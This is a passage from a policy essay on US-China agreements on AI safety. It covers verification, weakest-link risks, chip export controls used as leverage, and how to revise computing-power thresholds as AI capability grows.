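Inspections could also affect the race by showing each side how advanced the other is. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states that discover a wide gap compete less, but revealing capabilities can also increase the danger, presumably when the states turn out to be close. So a government might have a reason to refuse inspections even if it had nothing to hide.

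Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a lagging state holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile to each other or if the lagging state is not very capable. This restraint is less reliable between highly hostile rivals. Better relations between the United States and China could therefore reduce the danger even without a standard, and would make a standard easier to agree on.

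Critics think rivalry rules out AI treaties. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that if the United States accepted limits, other countries would take the chance to catch up or overtake it. They expect authoritarian governments to cheat, and doubt any government would give inspectors the deep access to models and data they would need.

The argument is strong against limits that bind only one side or that nobody can check. It is weaker against a limit that slows both sides and that each can verify. The disagreement is therefore largely about verification, but also about how dangerous AI is. McBride and Thierer think AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and a government that shared this view would see little reason to accept even a rule that bound both sides equally.

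An agreement also has to hold when states are tempted to break it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests choosing the kind of agreement that least improves the first defector's chance of winning. By this test, inspections alone may be a weak safeguard, because a state that kept full control of its chips could restart the race at once, even if inspectors discovered the violation promptly. Controls built into the chips could slow that state down, but each government would first have to trust that the other's chips had no hidden way around the controls.

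### When the least careful developer sets the risk

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished between shared goods that depend on everyone's total effort and those that depend on the smallest effort. Cutting greenhouse gases depends mainly on total effort, since a tonne less from any country helps equally. A sea wall around an island depends on the smallest effort, which makes it what economists call a weakest-link good. If each landowner builds one stretch, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, and raising the others achieves nothing.

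If AI safety worked like the sea wall, the result could be weak without a veto. In the earlier example, the ideal testing rules of A, B and C are 80, 50 and 20. If C tests at 20 and anyone can use its models, A and B gain no protection by testing at 80 or 50, so they may as well save the money and test at 20 too. The stronger reading of Underdal's law is then exactly right, because C gets its ideal without a treaty. It would therefore refuse anything stricter, although it would have accepted 40 if the alternative had been no testing at all.

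A weakest-link risk helps negotiators in one way, because a state can't free ride when its own low standard exposes it as much as anyone else. A government that is reluctant because it hopes others will do the work therefore has no reason to hold back, but this won't persuade a government that thinks the danger is small.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a similar situation among firms whose most advanced technology creates a shared risk of disaster. When the risk is high compared with profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot reliably see whether others have stopped, each holds out in the hope that another will give up first. Verification might therefore be enough to produce restraint among parties that already want it.

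Only some AI risks depend on the least careful developer, as the table shows.

| Risk | What determines it | What a strict coalition achieves without the reluctant state |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals or terrorists get help from a model | The least guarded model that is capable enough | Little, apart from delay |
| A developer loses control of a model | The combined risk from all developers | A reduction that depends on its members' share of the risk |
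| Thieves steal model weights | Each developer's security, unless an equally good model is easier to steal | Protection for models that outsiders cannot match |
| Faulty AI products harm customers | The rules in the country where the product is sold | Nearly full protection in members' own markets |

A standard that only some developers adopt can reduce the risk of accidents much more than the risk of misuse. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of a model in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is then about 23 per cent. If three of them adopt a standard that cuts their own risk to 1 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 12 per cent, even though the other two change nothing. But a criminal who could not misuse the three developers' models could turn to either of the other two.

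A strict coalition could still gain time against misuse if its members were well ahead, since the unguarded models would take a while to become dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that a coalition of the United States and China might gain a couple of years. The United States and its allies would gain only months without China, and they might lose some of that if stricter rules slowed them down.

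Safety research differs from both patterns because the best single effort matters most. If one developer finds a reliable way to control its models and publishes it, everyone can use the method. Reluctant governments can hold back a standard on testing or training much more easily than they can hold back research.

### Chips, models and markets as leverage

Governments that want a stricter AI rule could try to win over a reluctant government by offering or withholding advanced chips. Belfield proposes that an international agency certify countries' regulation of frontier AI, and that only certified countries be allowed to import the most advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) draws on a related 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others to certify jurisdictions.

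The suppliers would have considerable power. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each item under the main nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He also warns that the case for his approach would be much weaker if better algorithms or methods of training across scattered computers reduced the need for huge concentrations of chips.

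The United States briefly had a policy that followed some of this logic. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and the weights of some closed models. The rule gave better access to foreign organisations and countries that agreed to particular safety and security measures, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

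In November 2026 the Commerce Department formally withdrew it and issued a different one, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless they are for companies based in the United States.

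For those five countries, officials will consider American national security and foreign policy, the strength of each country's own export controls, and its help with enforcement. These criteria do not reward a country for testing models before release or reporting incidents. The new rule also ended the control on model weights, so the government can no longer use it as leverage.

The Pax Silica initiative, an American-led group for protecting AI supply chains, has similar priorities. ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute, reports that the group grew from seven signatories in December 2025 to 25 by the following August. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration that commits them to protecting sensitive technology from theft or transfer that would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage (reproduced in Tulsa Today's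 *Secure Foundations*, 2026).

The declaration proposes five working groups on innovation-friendly policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and AI security and resilience. The last group could take up model safety, but the declaration requires nothing of developers. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the initiative as a coalition to compete with China. The State Department has said the initiative is not meant to isolate any country, while China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups, according to VOA (2026).

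American leverage also affects partners. The Commerce Department released its chip rule the day after the declaration, and the rule covers Singapore, which had just signed. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also affects two other signatories: it requires licences for most shipments to the United Arab Emirates and makes it harder for Israeli companies to have advanced chips manufactured. The United States is evidently willing to use its position in the chip market against friendly governments, but so far it has used it mainly to keep computing power away from China.

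This could help safety indirectly. A longer lead would let American developers spend more time on testing without falling behind, if they chose to. The rule also requires records of who owns the customers of foreign data centres, and an international limit on training would need similar records. But a state that wants to keep its lead would withhold chips whatever China did, while a state that wants a common standard would have to release some once China complied.

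Releasing chips to a rival could make disaster more likely. In the race example, the slower state needed compensation worth 5. If the other state provided it in chips, and these let the slower state train more dangerous models, the chance of disaster might rise from 5 to 8 per cent. Each state would then lose 6 of the 10 that the safety rule was worth. Compensation in money, tariff cuts or medical technology would not have this effect.

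Offering older chips would be safer. CNA reported that Trump suggested in November that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, but China would value them less by then. Under Scher and colleagues' scheme, a country could receive chips but would have to keep them in monitored data centres. Renting computing power from abroad might be better still, since the supplier could cut it off after a violation. The November rule restricts such access, understandably, because Chinese companies currently get it without accepting any safety conditions.

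Access to markets and to finished models is less risky to offer, because using a model does not normally reveal how to build it. A certification scheme could let developers in any certified country sell AI services in all the others. This would probably influence middle-sized countries, which need foreign models and customers. It would influence China less, because China has its own developers and a very large domestic market.

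Pressure on China also invites retaliation. In September 2025 the United States extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and a month later China announced broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need. Both governments suspended their measures under a truce. After the new chip rule, China's commerce ministry again threatened countermeasures. Japan had no comparable way to retaliate against the United States and Britain in 1987.

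### Revising a rule while models improve

Lock-in is a bigger problem for AI than for most of the subjects Underdal and his successors studied. Suppose a measure of AI capability, such as the length of the tasks models can complete, doubles every four months. The table shows how much the measure would grow before negotiators revised a standard.

| Time between revisions | Doublings | Growth in the measure |
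|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 3 | 8 times |
| 2 years | 6 | 64 times |
| 5 years | 15 | About 33,000 times |

Capability would therefore double three times between annual revisions, so tests designed at the start of a year would be used on models eight times as capable by the end. If governments also had to circulate a change for six months before adopting it, as they do at the International Maritime Organization, capability would grow almost threefold in that time alone.

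These figures depend on the doubling time. If it were seven months, capability would grow only about 3.3 times in a year. An eightfold increase in measured capability also does not mean that danger increases eightfold. A standard that limited training would slow the growth, but Finke points out that a cap on computing power would not stop progress, because training data and algorithms would continue to improve.

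Proposals differ widely on how strict the initial standards should be and how often to revise them. Scholefield and colleagues found suggested thresholds for regulating a training run that ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. One proposal would have governments review the threshold at least once a year. Other researchers think thresholds may need revising every couple of months, which is hard to imagine if rival powers must consent to each revision.

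A fixed computing-power threshold can become too high or too low. As algorithms improve, developers can build a dangerous model with less computing power, so the threshold should fall. As computing power gets cheaper, more companies cross the threshold with models well behind the frontier, so there is a case for raising it to spare them the burden. If changes require unanimity, a state reluctant to regulate can block lowering the threshold, and a state keen to regulate can block raising it.

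Domestic laws avoid this by delegating the decision. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lets the EU's AI Office revise its threshold. Scher and colleagues' agreement would instead require the consent of only a few governments, with a council initially made up of the United States and China. That would prevent other countries from causing delays, but each of the two would still have a veto.

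Rivals might find it easier to agree on a schedule in advance. They could decide that the threshold will halve every year unless both vote to stop it. The rule would then get stricter by default, and either government could veto an attempt to stop the tightening. The more reluctant government would foresee this, however, and would probably demand a higher starting threshold or an easy way out of the agreement.

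Finke proposes that an agreement to limit computing power last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because no one has built a frontier data centre much faster than that, so signatories would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

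These terms should make it easier for a reluctant government to sign, because they reduce the fear of lock-in described in Harstad's model. But they also make the agreement easier to weaken later. If an extension needs everyone's consent, one government can end the agreement by refusing. A government can also threaten to withdraw to reopen the terms. Developers that expect the limit to expire can spend the final year preparing to train much larger models.

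Exit clauses vary widely across the earlier treaties Finke surveys. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships, let any member end it for everyone with two years' notice after an initial period, and Japan did so. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing possible attacks by terrorists or rogue states, which missile defences might prevent. If a treaty says nothing about leaving, international law generally requires every member's consent to end it. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI.

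Finke suggests a variation in which a named subset of signatories decides when to relax the limit. This would stop a single cautious state from keeping the limit in force forever. But if the subset had to include both the United States and China, the two governments most likely to disagree would keep their vetoes.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models an agreement with review dates while computing power grows, suggests that frequent reviews could also support cooperation, because repeated renewal would give each state more future dealings to lose. The model omits renegotiation, so it can't show whether this benefit would outweigh the hard bargaining that Fearon expects when the future matters more. Short agreements with a strong expectation of renewal look like the best compromise for a technology that changes this quickly, but two governments would have to keep agreeing to renew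 them for as long as the danger lasted.

### Different sticking points on different issues

If China is more reluctant about inspections and the United States about limits on training, the two governments could trade one for the other. Suppose inspections would leave the United States 8 points better off and China 3 points worse off, while training limits would leave China 8 points better off and the United States 3 points worse off. If they negotiated each clause separately, each government would veto one and neither clause would pass. Accepting both would leave each government 5 points better off.

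Rivalry makes it important how the package divides the gains. If each government subtracts half of the other's gain from its own, both will accept only if neither gains more than twice as much as the other. Both would readily accept a package worth 5 to each. If the limit were worth 20 to China instead of 8, China would gain 17 from the package, and the United States would refuse it even though it would still gain 5.

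Even measures that slow neither side can take time to put into practice. Before the November summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would discuss how to warn each other about AI safety problems and how to share methods of testing advanced systems, according to VOA. But the emergency notification mechanism officials had discussed in September was not yet working.

Including issues beyond AI would give negotiators more to trade, since China wants lower American tariffs and the United States wants reliable supplies of rare earths and larger farm exports. But each government would have to believe that the other will deliver. CNA reports that the two countries had still not completed a deal for each to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade, and that Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, leaving Trump less able to keep his promises. American officials also disagreed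 openly about chip exports. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, said China did not know who in Washington it could talk to.
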